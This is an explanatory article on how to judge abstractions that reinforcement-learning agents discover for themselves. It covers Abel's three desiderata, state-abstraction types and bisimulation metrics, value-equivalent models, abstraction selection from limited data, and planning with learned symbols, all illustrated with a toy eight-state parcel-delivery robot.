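# How to judge whether an agent's self-discovered abstractions are good

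## What is an abstraction, and why is it hard to say when one is good?

An abstraction is a mapping from a detailed description to a coarser one that treats some different things as the same. A metro map, for example, keeps the order of the stations and the places where lines cross, but leaves out the streets above, the true distances and the bends in the track. Anything that acts in a complicated world needs abstractions. *The value of abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) describes a hiker west of a river who needs to reach a camp on the east side. The hiker can think "cross the river, then walk to the camp", because "west of the river" covers many exact positions and "cross the river" covers many exact sequences of steps. Planning the same trip one leg movement at a time would be impractical, because learning and planning get exponentially harder as problems get bigger.

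Designers often build the abstraction into an artificial agent in advance. AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself and started without specialist chess knowledge, but its designers gave it the legal moves and represented the board as an 8 × 8 array of squares. Konidaris (2019) argues in *On the necessity of abstraction* that a general-purpose agent has to build its own description of each new problem. A robot with a camera and jointed arms instead receives coloured pixels and sends out motor commands. The same chess position produces different pixels on every board, in every light and from every angle, and nobody can prepare a suitable description in advance for every task the robot may face, from chess to flight scheduling to juggling.

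An abstraction is self-discovered when the agent, not a designer, chose the groupings. For example, *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes an agent that acquires some skills, builds a representation for planning with them, and then treats the result as a new problem in which to look for further skills. Each pass through the loop leaves the agent with coarser actions and states. No person picks or names the groups, so no person has vetted them.

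Researchers do not agree on what to look for when judging an abstraction. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents learn skills, says it is "still not clear what constitutes good structure". It lists several things that a hierarchy of skills might improve: exploration, working out which earlier decision earned a reward, transfer to new tasks, planning, and people's ability to follow what the agent is doing. A hierarchy that helps with one of these may do little for another, and one poorly suited to the task can make the agent learn more slowly than it would with no hierarchy.

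### A robot with eight states

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to act from rewards. It usually models a decision problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, the rewards R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

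A simple example is a warehouse robot whose only job is to deliver a parcel at the dock. The robot is in the store or at the dock, the parcel is held by the robot or lying in the store, and a lamp is on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The lamp does not change during an episode, which is one run of the task. The robot has three actions: *move* takes it to the other room, *grab* picks up the parcel, and *deliver* hands the parcel over at the dock. An action that does not apply, such as *grab* at the dock, does nothing. The only reward is 1 for delivering the parcel, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces the reward's value by a tenth.

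A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. The best achievable value, V*, satisfies the equation

V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. For the robot it is easy to solve backwards from the dock. Each row below stands for two states, one with the lamp on and one with it off.

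| Room | Parcel | Best action | Value V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | held | deliver | 1 |
| Store | held | move | 0.9 |
| Store | not held | grab | 0.81 |
| Dock | not held | move | 0.729 |

### Grouping states, actions and observations

A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each ground state, meaning a state of the original problem, to an abstract state. The agent then acts on the abstract state alone. Four candidates for the robot span the range from no compression to total compression:

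- The identity abstraction keeps all eight states apart.
- The lamp-blind abstraction ignores the lamp, which leaves the four rows of the table.
- The best-action abstraction merges all states that share a best action. This leaves three groups: two *grab* states, two *deliver* states and four *move* states.
- The single-state abstraction merges everything into one.

An agent can group actions too. An option, or skill, is a multi-step action with conditions for starting, a policy to follow and a rule for stopping. The robot might have an option called *fetch*, which can start whenever the robot lacks the parcel. Its policy is to move if the robot is at the dock and grab if it is in the store, and it stops once the robot holds the parcel. An option's usefulness depends heavily on its stopping rule. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, observe that existing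 discovery methods aim each option at every aspect of a state. The robot would have one option for reaching "in the store, holding the parcel, lamp on" and another for the same state with the lamp off. Such options work only in narrow regions, and their number eventually explodes. Bagaria and colleagues propose an algorithm that picks out a few relevant features for each subgoal, so the robot's subgoal could be just "holding the parcel".

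A symbol, or predicate, names a set of ground states, and a planner can reason with that name. For example, *Holding* could name the four states in which the robot has the parcel. A planner that has the rule "*fetch* makes *Holding* true" then needs no facts about grippers. *From Skills to Symbols* uses the agent's own high-level actions to derive the sets that planning requires. In *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2015), a symbol instead names a probability distribution over states, which suits a skill that does not always end in the same place.

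A latent variable is an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain what is observed. Suppose the robot had no sensor in its gripper but recorded extra strain in both wheel motors on some trips. "Parcel held" would then be a latent variable that explains the strain in both motors.

Two quantities from information theory describe how much of the original detail survives. Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of bits needed to state the value of X. If the robot's eight states are equally likely, stating which one it is in takes 3 bits, one each for the room, the parcel and the lamp. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the average number of bits you learn about X from knowing Y, where H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains in X once Y is known. A state description that leaves out the lamp gives 2 of the robot's 3 bits. Because the robot can ignore the lamp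 in this task, the lamp gives 0 bits about the best action. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses mutual information to cap the detail about states and actions that an abstraction may keep.

### Abel's three desiderata

In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) proposes three properties that a good abstraction of states or actions should have in any environment and with any learning algorithm. Abel gives a way to measure each property but does not claim that the list is complete.

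D1 is efficient creation, which means the agent should be able to compute or learn the abstraction without prohibitive effort, measured by the data or computation required.

D2, efficient decision making, means that planning or learning should go faster with the abstraction than without it. Abel measures this by the computation planning needs, or by the sample complexity of learning, which is roughly the number of poor decisions an agent makes before it settles into near-optimal behaviour. The number of abstract states sometimes serves as a stand-in, because most worst-case bounds on planning and learning grow with the size of the MDP.

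D3, near-optimality, requires that the agent should still be able to find a policy that solves the original problem well enough. Value loss measures the expected reward lost by using the best policy the abstraction can express instead of the best policy without it. Formally, each policy π_φ that the abstraction can express has a largest gap V*(s) − V^π_φ(s) over all states s, and the value loss is the smallest of these largest gaps.

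D1 rules out a great deal. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a problem's structure often takes more samples and computation than solving the problem directly. The extra effort is worthwhile only if the agent can reuse what it found, for instance over many later tasks. Even-Dar and Mansour, whose result Abel cites, also proved that finding the most compressed state abstraction is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

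### Any two of the three come cheaply

Abel then shows that each property is trivial to satisfy by itself. The identity abstraction satisfies D1 because it takes no work to create, and D3 because it loses no value. An abstraction that merges all states into one and leaves the agent a single action satisfies D2 because planning in it is as fast as possible.

Satisfying two of D1, D2 and D3 is hardly more difficult than satisfying one. The identity abstraction satisfies D1 and D3 but not D2, since the robot still has to plan over all eight states. The single-state abstraction satisfies D1 and D2, because it requires neither data nor computation and makes planning trivial. It fails D3, because a robot that must do the same thing in every situation cannot grab, then move, then deliver. (Abel's heading for this second case is right, but the sentence beneath it lists D1 and D3 by mistake.)

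For an abstraction that satisfies D2 and D3 but not D1, Abel supposes that the agent first solves the whole problem and then groups the states by their best action. The robot ends up with three abstract states and can still express the perfect policy, which is to grab in the first, move in the second and deliver in the third. This fails D1 because the agent had to find the best policy before it could build the abstraction that should have helped find it.

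Grouping by best action does not always preserve the optimal policy, according to a theorem of Li, Walsh and Littman that Abel reproduces earlier in the thesis. Yet Abel writes that the optimal policy of the three-group problem is guaranteed to be optimal in the original one. The parcel robot shows how this can fail. To plan with groups, an agent needs an abstract MDP whose states are the groups, and Abel constructs one by taking a weighted average over the members of each group. When the robot is in the store without the parcel, *grab* takes it to "store, parcel held" and *move* takes it to "dock, parcel not held". Both states belong to the *move* group, so in the three-group model the two actions lead to the same group for the same reward, whatever the weights, and a planner could choose either. If it picks *move*, the robot goes back and forth between the two rooms forever and earns nothing.

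The three groups still pass D3 on Abel's measure, because value loss depends only on the best policy the groups can express, and the optimal policy is among them. An agent that kept its earlier solution would be fine, but one that discarded it and planned again might not be. Abel notes that being able to represent a good policy is necessary for learning one but not sufficient. A safer rule is to merge two states only if they share both their best action and their optimal value. The same theorem guarantees that this stricter grouping preserves the optimal policy. For the robot, it splits the *move* group in two (the values are 0.9 and 0.729), which restores the lamp-blind abstraction. The agent must still solve the problem first, so D1 fails as before. The example is also a reason for caution about using the number of abstract states as a stand-in for D2, since that count ranks three groups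 above four even though the three-group model can send the robot back and forth forever.

The abstractions worth looking for do reasonably well on all three properties. The lamp-blind abstraction is a candidate because it halves the number of states, loses no value, and can be found without solving the task. An agent can find it by checking that the lamp affects neither the rewards nor the outcomes of actions. That check takes experience, though, and a real warehouse has thousands of lamps, labels and scuff marks.

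### No single best abstraction

Each desideratum is a matter of degree, so choosing an abstraction usually involves a tradeoff. Ho and colleagues give the example of a camper who has to walk to a bridge every morning. The camper can learn every tree and shortcut to find a very efficient route, or learn to head for the river and take a simple path from there, which makes the walk longer but leaves much less to learn. The better choice depends on how much time there is for learning. According to Rosas, it also changes during learning, so an agent should start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the error from incomplete learning has shrunk to about the size of the error the abstraction causes.

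Even with the task and the agent fixed, one level of abstraction may not be enough. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that choose subgoals on the way to a distant goal, using an abstraction factor k that in effect divides all distances by k. In the paper's model, a state d steps from the goal has the value −(1 − γ^(d/k)) / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and k = 1, states 50 and 60 steps from the goal differ in value by only about 0.03, which gives the agent little basis for choosing between them. With k = 10, they differ by about 0.59. Close to the goal, the smaller k separates states better. States one and two steps away differ by 0.9 with k = 1 but by only about 0.10 with k = 10. The best k therefore grows with the distance to the goal, and in the experiments no single k was best at all distances.

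Abel says it is unclear whether there is a single optimal abstraction, because the answer depends on whether sample efficiency, safety, eventual performance or reliability matters most for the agent, and on what resources the agent has.

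## Does the abstraction keep what good decisions need?

An abstraction has planning sufficiency if it keeps everything an agent needs to choose or evaluate plans correctly. This is a stricter requirement than the near-optimality on Abel's list, because the agent must be able to express a good policy and also find it, usually with a model or value estimates built from the abstract states alone.

### Five types of state abstraction

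In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted other researchers' state abstractions into five types. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) briefly states the types and their guarantees.

The definitions use action values. Q^π(s, a) is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that acts optimally after a, and V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions. The table lists the types from finest to coarsest.

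| Type | What merged states must share | Robot states left | Is the best abstract plan optimal? | Does Q-learning find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | the one-step model: rewards, and probabilities of reaching each group | 4 | yes | yes |
| All-policy values | Q^π for every action and policy | 4 | yes | yes |
| Optimal action values | Q* for every action | 4 | yes | yes |
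| Best action and its value | the best action and V* | 4 | yes | yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| Best action | the best action | 3 | not always | not always |

Bisimulation compares the probabilities of reaching groups, not single states. The robot's states "store, parcel held, lamp on" and "store, parcel held, lamp off" therefore qualify, even though *move* takes them to different ground states. States that share a one-step model also share the values of all policies, and so on down the table. ("All policies" here means all policies that treat merged states alike. A policy that reacted to the lamp could give two otherwise identical states different values.)

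Q-learning estimates action values directly from experience. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the abstract state and action towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate at the next abstract state. If merged states share only the best action and its value, the values of worse actions may differ between them. The estimates for those actions then depend on which of the merged states the agent visits more, and can keep drifting as its behaviour changes. Walsh and colleagues report that an optimal action still has the highest estimate.

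For the parcel robot, the first four types all give the abstraction that ignores the lamp. Its four groups all have different values, so an abstraction that preserves V* cannot merge any of them. On other problems, the types can give different abstractions. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 now and another gives a reward of 1 a step later, and both have a value of 0.9 to the robot. An abstraction based on optimal action values can merge these states, but bisimulation must keep them separate because their immediate rewards differ.

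Walsh and colleagues give a larger example, a grid world in which the agent can also change a colour and a counter, each with d settings. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, but the penalty for changing the colour grows with its current setting. The optimal action values therefore depend on the colour but not the counter, so an abstraction that preserves them must keep the colour and the agent's two coordinates. The best action and its value depend on neither the colour nor the counter, so an abstraction that preserves only these keeps just the coordinates. An abstraction that preserves only the best action keeps a single coordinate, and standard planning with it gives a suboptimal policy. Preserving the best action and its value thus gives the smallest abstract model that still guarantees optimal planning.

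Bisimulation takes less computation to check than the abstraction types based on optimal values, because an agent that knows the one-step model can check it without solving the problem first.

### How the three-group robot loses its way

The best-action abstraction merges "store, parcel held" with "dock, parcel not held", so a robot that plans with it can go back and forth forever, as the previous section showed. The numbers measure how much information this merge loses.

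Suppose the abstract model gives the merged states equal weight. *Move* then leads from the merged group to "dock, parcel held" half the time and to "store, parcel not held" the other half. Call the group's value x. From "store, parcel not held", both *grab* and *move* lead to the merged group, so that state is worth 0.9x. This gives

x = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9x),

so x is about 0.756, and *grab* and *move* tie at about 0.68. In the real warehouse *grab* is worth 0.81 and *move* only 0.656.

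Better weights would not help. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied a related method that assigns one value to each group, and found that it helps to weight states by how often a suitable policy visits them. A robot that starts in the store and acts optimally never visits the dock without the parcel, so "store, parcel held" would get all the weight. The group's value would then be 0.9, which is correct for every state the robot visits. But *grab* and *move* would still tie, now at 0.81, because both lead to the same group.

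Q-learning has the same problem because the two actions earn the same immediate reward and have the same abstract successor. Walsh and colleagues point out that policy search may still work. A robot that tries whole policies in the warehouse and compares their total rewards will soon learn which ones deliver parcels. Whether an abstraction is sufficient therefore depends partly on how the agent uses it.

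The merged group also breaks the Markov property. Just after the robot grabs the parcel, *move* takes it to the dock with the parcel in its gripper, but just after it walks to the dock with nothing, *move* takes it back to the store. Both situations have the same abstract state, so the next abstract state depends on history that the abstraction has discarded. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) points out that existing guarantees for learning a model and for state abstraction do not simply combine when the agent collects its data through the abstraction.

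### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact agreement is rare outside toy problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow an abstraction to merge two states if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the best policy of the abstract model loses at most

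2ε / (1 − γ)²

in any ground state. (If rewards run up to RMax and ε is a fraction of RMax, the bound becomes 2ε·RMax / (1 − γ)².)

The proof has three steps:

1. The abstract model averages over states whose action values lie within ε of each other, which introduces an error of at most ε. Planning repeats the averaging at every future step, with each error discounted, so an abstract action value is off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ).
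2. The agent picks the action with the highest abstract value. The model may underrate the truly best action by ε / (1 − γ) and overrate the chosen one by the same amount, so a single choice costs at most 2ε / (1 − γ).
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step. Summing the discounted costs divides by 1 − γ once more.

The two factors of 1 − γ make the bound weak for agents that look far ahead. No policy can earn more than 1 / (1 − γ) in total, so the bound gives no information once ε reaches (1 − γ) / 2. That threshold is 0.05 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.005 for 0.99.

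Ignoring the lamp, the robot's two most similar states are the two in which it lacks the parcel. *Grab* is worth 0.81 in the store and 0.656 at the dock, and the other two actions differ by less, so ε must be at least 0.154 to merge the states. The bound is then about 31, in a problem where the most the robot can earn is 1. Such a pessimistic bound is justified here, because merging the states leads to a plan that fails from the dock. If the two states are weighted equally, *grab* succeeds half the time in the abstract model and *move* achieves nothing, since the robot stays within the merged group. The planner therefore always chooses *grab* in that group, and a robot that starts at the dock never gets the parcel.

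Other problems allow far more merging than the bound suggests. Abel and colleagues tested the method on five small problems with a discount factor of 0.95, for which the bound becomes vacuous at ε = 0.025. In a taxi task, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.025 reduced the number of states with no loss of value, but compressing further reduced reward. In a random problem with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so exact merging removed none, while raising ε gradually reduced both the number of states and the reward. The researchers solved each problem before building the abstraction, so these experiments show what compression is possible but not how an agent would find it.

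An agent can avoid solving the problem first by comparing rewards and transition probabilities instead of action values. But small errors in the transitions add up, and the bound that Abel and colleagues prove for this case is much looser:

2ε (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of ground states. For the eight-state robot, it is vacuous once ε exceeds about 0.0007.

Part of this sensitivity to the length of the task is unavoidable. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, analyse episodes of fixed length H. In their analysis, η_R is the largest difference in reward between states merged into the same group, and η_P is the largest difference in those states' probabilities of reaching each group, summed over the groups. An agent that treats each group as a single state can lose up to Hη_R + ½H²η_P per episode, and this bound is tight up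 to a constant factor. In the worst case, any agent that acts through an inexact abstraction keeps losing reward in every episode, however much experience it has.

### Measuring how different two states are

Bisimulation itself is all or nothing, so a tiny difference in one reward is enough to keep two states apart. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. As *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the distance combines the difference in rewards with the difference in where the states lead. A standard form is

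d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d( T(· | s, a), T(· | t, a) ) ].

W_d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, one usually computes d by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

When outcomes are certain, as they are for the robot, W_d is just the distance between the two next states. States that differ only in the lamp are at distance 0. The best-action abstraction merges "store, parcel held" and "dock, parcel not held", but the metric puts them far apart. *Move* takes the first to "dock, parcel held" and the second to "store, parcel not held". From those states, *deliver* earns 1 and 0 respectively and leads to states that are 0.81 apart, so the distance after *move* is 1 +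 0.9 × 0.81 = 1.729. Discounting once more gives 0.9 × 1.729, or about 1.56, for the original pair. Their optimal action values differ by at most 0.171, so the metric is much stronger evidence against the merge.

Computing the distance exactly takes a lot of computation because the agent has to compare whole distributions for every pair of states and every action. Practical methods usually compare states only under the agent's current policy, or estimate the distance from samples. The results on learned representations below show the problems these shortcuts can cause.

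### Relabelling actions as well as states

The abstractions so far depend on an action having the same effect in all the states they merge. Suppose instead that the robot has numbered buttons, and the lamp determines what two of them do. When the lamp is on, button 1 moves the robot and button 2 grabs. When it is off, they swap. No two of the eight states are now bisimilar, because the same button has different effects in the two states of each pair. But the problem is no harder for anyone who knows about the swap.

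An MDP homomorphism captures this kind of sameness. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a framework for abstraction on this basis. A homomorphism consists of a function f that maps ground states to abstract states and, for each state s, a function g_s that maps the actions available there to abstract actions. It must preserve rewards and transitions:

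R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a), and
T′(x | f(s), g_s(a)) = the total probability of reaching any state in group x from s under a.

For the robot with swapped buttons, g_s translates button 1 into *move* when the lamp is on and into *grab* when it is off. This reduces the problem to four states again, and the optimal policy for the four-state problem, translated back into button presses, is optimal in the original. The planner can ignore the lamp, but translating its actions into button presses still requires knowing whether the lamp is on.

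*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that, under suitable conditions, near-optimal performance is still possible when the abstract process is not Markov. So the Markov property is a convenient sign that an abstraction is sufficient, but not a requirement.

### Models that only get the values right

An agent that plans with a learned model can also ask how much of the world the model has to reproduce. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer that it needs only the parts that affect the calculation of values. In that calculation, an agent takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, and computes the Bellman update

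(B_π v)(s) = the expected value of R(s, a) + γ v(s′), with a drawn from π and s′ from the model.

Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same Bellman updates for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets. A warehouse robot's model could wrongly predict that a lamp flickers at random and still be value equivalent to the real warehouse for all policies and functions that ignore the lamp.

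According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the class of acceptable models shrinks as the sets grow, until only the true environment remains. If the sets are too small, a model can evaluate the best policy perfectly and still be useless for finding it. Suppose the only policy in the parcel robot's set is the optimal one, which grabs the parcel when the robot is in the store without it. No update then depends on what the model predicts for *move* in that state, so the model could wrongly predict that *move* takes the robot to the dock with a parcel in its gripper. A planner would value *move* at 0.9, choose it over *grab* at 0.81, and send the robot off with nothing to deliver.

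*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) restricts the functions to the actual value functions of the chosen policies, and the economics survey identifies this as the version closest to how MuZero trains. MuZero is a game-playing program that, unlike AlphaZero, learns its own model for planning. Its training compares its predicted rewards, values and policies with targets, but not its predicted next state.

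Training of this kind is biased when the model is random. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual loss equals the error one wants to reduce plus the variance of the values the model predicts. Suppose the robot's gripper slips half the time, so that the state after a *grab* is worth either 0.9 or about 0.74. The loss penalizes a model with the correct probabilities for this spread, but not a model that always predicts one imaginary state worth 0.82.

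Voelcker and colleagues remove the bias by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. This corrects the model's training, but they recommend a separate, standard loss for learning the values of individual states. They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough for correct one-step value predictions even in a random environment, so the imaginary state can be used to compute values even though the robot will never be in it. In some of their experiments, however, a corrected random model performed better.

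### Choosing an abstraction from limited data

An agent rarely knows the size of its abstraction errors, and has to estimate them from the same data it uses to learn the model. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that builds a model from a fixed dataset and then acts optimally according to that model. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value loss is at most

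2 / (1 − γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error).

The approximation error is ε_R + γ RMax ε_T / (2(1 − γ)), where ε_R and ε_T measure how far a state's rewards and transitions can lie from the average of its group. More data does not reduce it. The estimation error is

RMax / (1 − γ) × √( ln(2NA / δ) / (2n) ),

where N is the number of abstract states, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of samples for the least-sampled pair of abstract state and action. It shrinks as data accumulates, and it is smaller for coarse abstractions because they pool the experience of many states. A coarse but inaccurate abstraction can therefore be the better choice while data is scarce.

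The agent cannot measure the approximation error directly, because that would require a good model of the ground states, and an agent with such a model would have little need for the abstraction. Jiang and colleagues instead compare a coarse abstraction with a finer one that subdivides its groups. The agent computes action values with the coarse model, then updates them once using the finer model. If any value changes by at least twice the finer model's estimation error (calculated with δ/3 in place of δ), the agent adopts the finer abstraction. Otherwise it keeps the coarse one.

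Jiang and colleagues prove that, even if neither candidate is exact, the loss bound for the chosen abstraction is within a factor proportional to 1 / (1 − γ) of the bound for the better candidate. They also extend the method to longer chains of successively finer abstractions. The proof assumes independent samples that cover every state and action, which an agent exploring on its own usually won't have.

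For the robot, the procedure correctly ignores the lamp, because splitting the groups by lamp changes no action value. The choice between three groups and four is harder. With evenly spread data, the value of *move* in the merged group is 0.756 under the three-group model. Under the four-group model, it is 0.9 in the store and 0.613 at the dock, so the largest change is about 0.144. For δ = 0.05, the threshold falls to that level only after about 70,000 samples of each pair of abstract state and action. Until then, the robot keeps the three-group abstraction, which can leave it wandering forever. The guarantee still holds, but only because the loss bounds for both candidates are vacuous for most of that time.

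### Learned representations in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called an encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the agent learns its policy and values from that list. Researchers add training objectives meant to make the encoder keep what matters and drop the rest, rather than defining in advance which observations to group together.

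One popular objective is self-prediction, in which the agent predicts its own next representation. *R2R2* (2026) gives the loss as the average of

‖ g(φ(s), a) − sg(φ(s′)) ‖²,

where φ is the encoder, g is a learned predictor, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the target as fixed during each update. Stop-gradient is important for stability. An encoder that maps every observation to the same point would make the loss zero, and without stop-gradient, training could reduce the loss simply by pulling the targets towards the predictions.

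Bisimulation requires a representation to predict both rewards and its own next value. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that a representation preserves the one-step model if it meets both conditions. The robot needs both. The single-state abstraction predicts its own future perfectly but cannot predict when *deliver* will earn a reward. The three-group abstraction predicts every reward correctly but cannot predict where *move* will lead from the merged group.

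Luo and colleagues tested whether bisimulation-type metrics add anything to these simpler objectives. They compared five methods that train the encoder to reproduce such distances with two baselines that do not: SAC, a standard algorithm with no extra objective for the encoder, and DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction. The tests covered 370 combinations of simulated control task and distraction, such as random sensor noise or a video playing in the background.

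SimSR, a metric method, achieved the best results on tasks with direct state readings, but the metric was not the main reason. SimSR also uses self-prediction and normalises its representation to a fixed scale, and its performance on noisy tasks depended heavily on the self-prediction. Adding a similar normalisation to DeepMDP raised its score on one difficult task, turning an object with a robotic finger, from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. The original SimSR scored 885. Across six selected tasks, SimSR and the normalised DeepMDP performed about equally well.

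To isolate the effect of the metric, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder that had no influence on the agent's behaviour. They scored it with a denoising factor,

(N − P) / (N + P),

where P is the average distance between representations of observations that differ only in irrelevant noise, and N is the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations. The maximum is 1. Encoders trained only on a metric filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only on self-prediction, and adding a metric to self-prediction generally brought no improvement.

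The denoising factor measures only one side of sufficiency. The robot's three-group abstraction ignores the lamp completely, so P is 0 and the abstraction gets a perfect score, even though it merges two states that a planner must keep apart. Evaluators therefore still need to measure the rewards an agent earns as well.

Theory partly explains the weak results. The exact bisimulation metric ignores irrelevant noise by construction, but it takes too much computation for these tasks, so all five methods approximate variants that depend on the agent's policy. If a half-trained robot happens to grab when the lamp is on and wander when it is off, a policy-based metric will treat the lamp as important. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies two further faults in the usual policy-based definition. It misses certain cases, and it gives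 rewards and transitions fixed weights throughout the calculation. The paper's replacement compares state-action pairs and adapts the weights. It improved SimSR and another metric method on two sets of simulated control tasks, so better metrics may still be worthwhile. Luo and colleagues' isolated test would show whether the gain comes from better filtering.

Good prediction does not guarantee good planning either. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that a representation can predict well without being organised to support search or control. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can happen to an agent that chooses among candidate abstractions by how well each predicts its own labels. Because coarse labels are easy to predict, a coarse candidate that merges states with different best actions can outscore the correct one whatever the agent does.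 The agent cannot discover the mistake from data it collects while acting through the coarse abstraction. The agent's regret, the total reward lost compared with optimal behaviour, then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Predicting raw observations instead of labels removes this flaw but can introduce another. Kandemir and Çelikok show that an agent that explores to learn how states produce observations can keep choosing a worse action just because it yields varied observations. They recommend judging all candidate abstractions by how well they predict value, since every candidate then predicts the same thing. The existing algorithm GOLF does this, and they prove that its regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that one of the candidates is correct and that rewards depend only on the abstract state and the action.

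## Can the agent plan reliably with the symbols it invents?

The previous section judged abstractions by whether they preserve the value of actions. A more basic question for an agent that plans with multi-step skills is whether it can run every skill in a planned sequence. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez work out which symbols an agent needs to answer that question.

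### Testing a plan one skill at a time

The test uses two sets of states for each skill o. The starting set I(o) contains the states in which the agent can run the skill. The image of a set X contains every state the agent might end up in after running the skill from somewhere in X:

Im(X, o) = { s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X }.

A plan is feasible if the agent is certain to be able to run every skill in it, wherever in the set Z it starts and however the earlier skills turn out. For a plan o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, the test goes as follows:

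1. Check that Z lies entirely inside I(o₁). If any state falls outside, the plan is not feasible.
2. Compute the image Z₁ = Im(Z, o₁).
3. Check that Z₁ lies inside I(o₂), compute Z₂ = Im(Z₁, o₂), and carry on in the same way to the last skill.

A goal counts as a final skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states, so checking whether a plan reaches the goal means checking whether this last skill can start.

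The parcel robot has the skill *fetch*, which can start whenever the robot lacks the parcel. Suppose it also has the skill *drop-off*, which can start whenever the robot holds the parcel, moves to the dock if necessary and delivers. If the robot knows that it lacks the parcel, but not which room it is in or whether the lamp is on, Z contains four states, the same four in which *fetch* can start. *Fetch* always ends in the store with the parcel held, so Z₁ contains two states, one for each lamp setting. Both are among the four states in which *drop-off* can start, so the plan is feasible. If the second skill were the basic action *deliver*, which works only at the dock, the plan would fail the test because the robot is in the store in both Z₁ states.

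The robot needs only the symbol *Holding* and its negation to plan with *fetch* and *drop-off*. The negation merges "store, parcel not held" with "dock, parcel not held". This merge does no harm here because *fetch* works from both rooms, whereas in the previous section it left a robot grabbing at nothing in the dock forever.

### Why these symbols are necessary and sufficient

Starting sets and images are sufficient because the test uses nothing else. The argument that they are necessary depends on the test being exact, meaning that a plan is feasible if and only if it passes. A one-skill plan is feasible exactly when Z lies inside the starting set, so an agent that judges all such plans correctly has in effect worked out the starting set. For longer plans, it must also know which starting sets contain each image.

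That does not always require the exact image. The robot could record the result of *fetch* as *Holding*, forget that it is in the store, and still judge every plan made of *fetch* and *drop-off* correctly. *From Skills to Symbols* calls a model "suitable" if it meets this weaker standard. Exact images become necessary once any set of states may be a goal, because each goal adds another starting set to check.

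A new skill can have the same effect. Suppose the robot learns *carry*, which can start only when the robot is in the store holding the parcel, and which takes the parcel to the dock. If the robot has recorded the result of *fetch* as *Holding*, two of those four states lie outside the starting set of *carry*, so the test rejects *fetch* followed by *carry*, although the plan would work. The robot now also needs a symbol for the room.

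Images can be arbitrarily hard to compute, because a skill might send every state to its own unrelated successor, with no pattern to summarise. The method becomes practical when skills end predictably. If a skill always ends in the same set of states wherever it started, one symbol can stand for that set. The agent can then draw a graph with an arrow from each skill to every skill that can always run after it, and plan by finding a path through the graph. Other skills fix some variables and leave the rest unchanged. For example, *fetch* fixes the room and the parcel but not the lamp. The image of such a skill combines the fixed values with whatever the agent already knew about the other variables. A skill such as "walk through the door you are facing" fits neither pattern, but the agent can split it into one skill per door.

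*From Skills to Symbols* first tests this in a simulated playroom that the agent perceives through 33 measurements. The researchers wrote the starting sets and end states by hand, and a standard planner used them to find a 13-skill plan in about 3 milliseconds. A simple search that worked directly on the sets took about 3 seconds.

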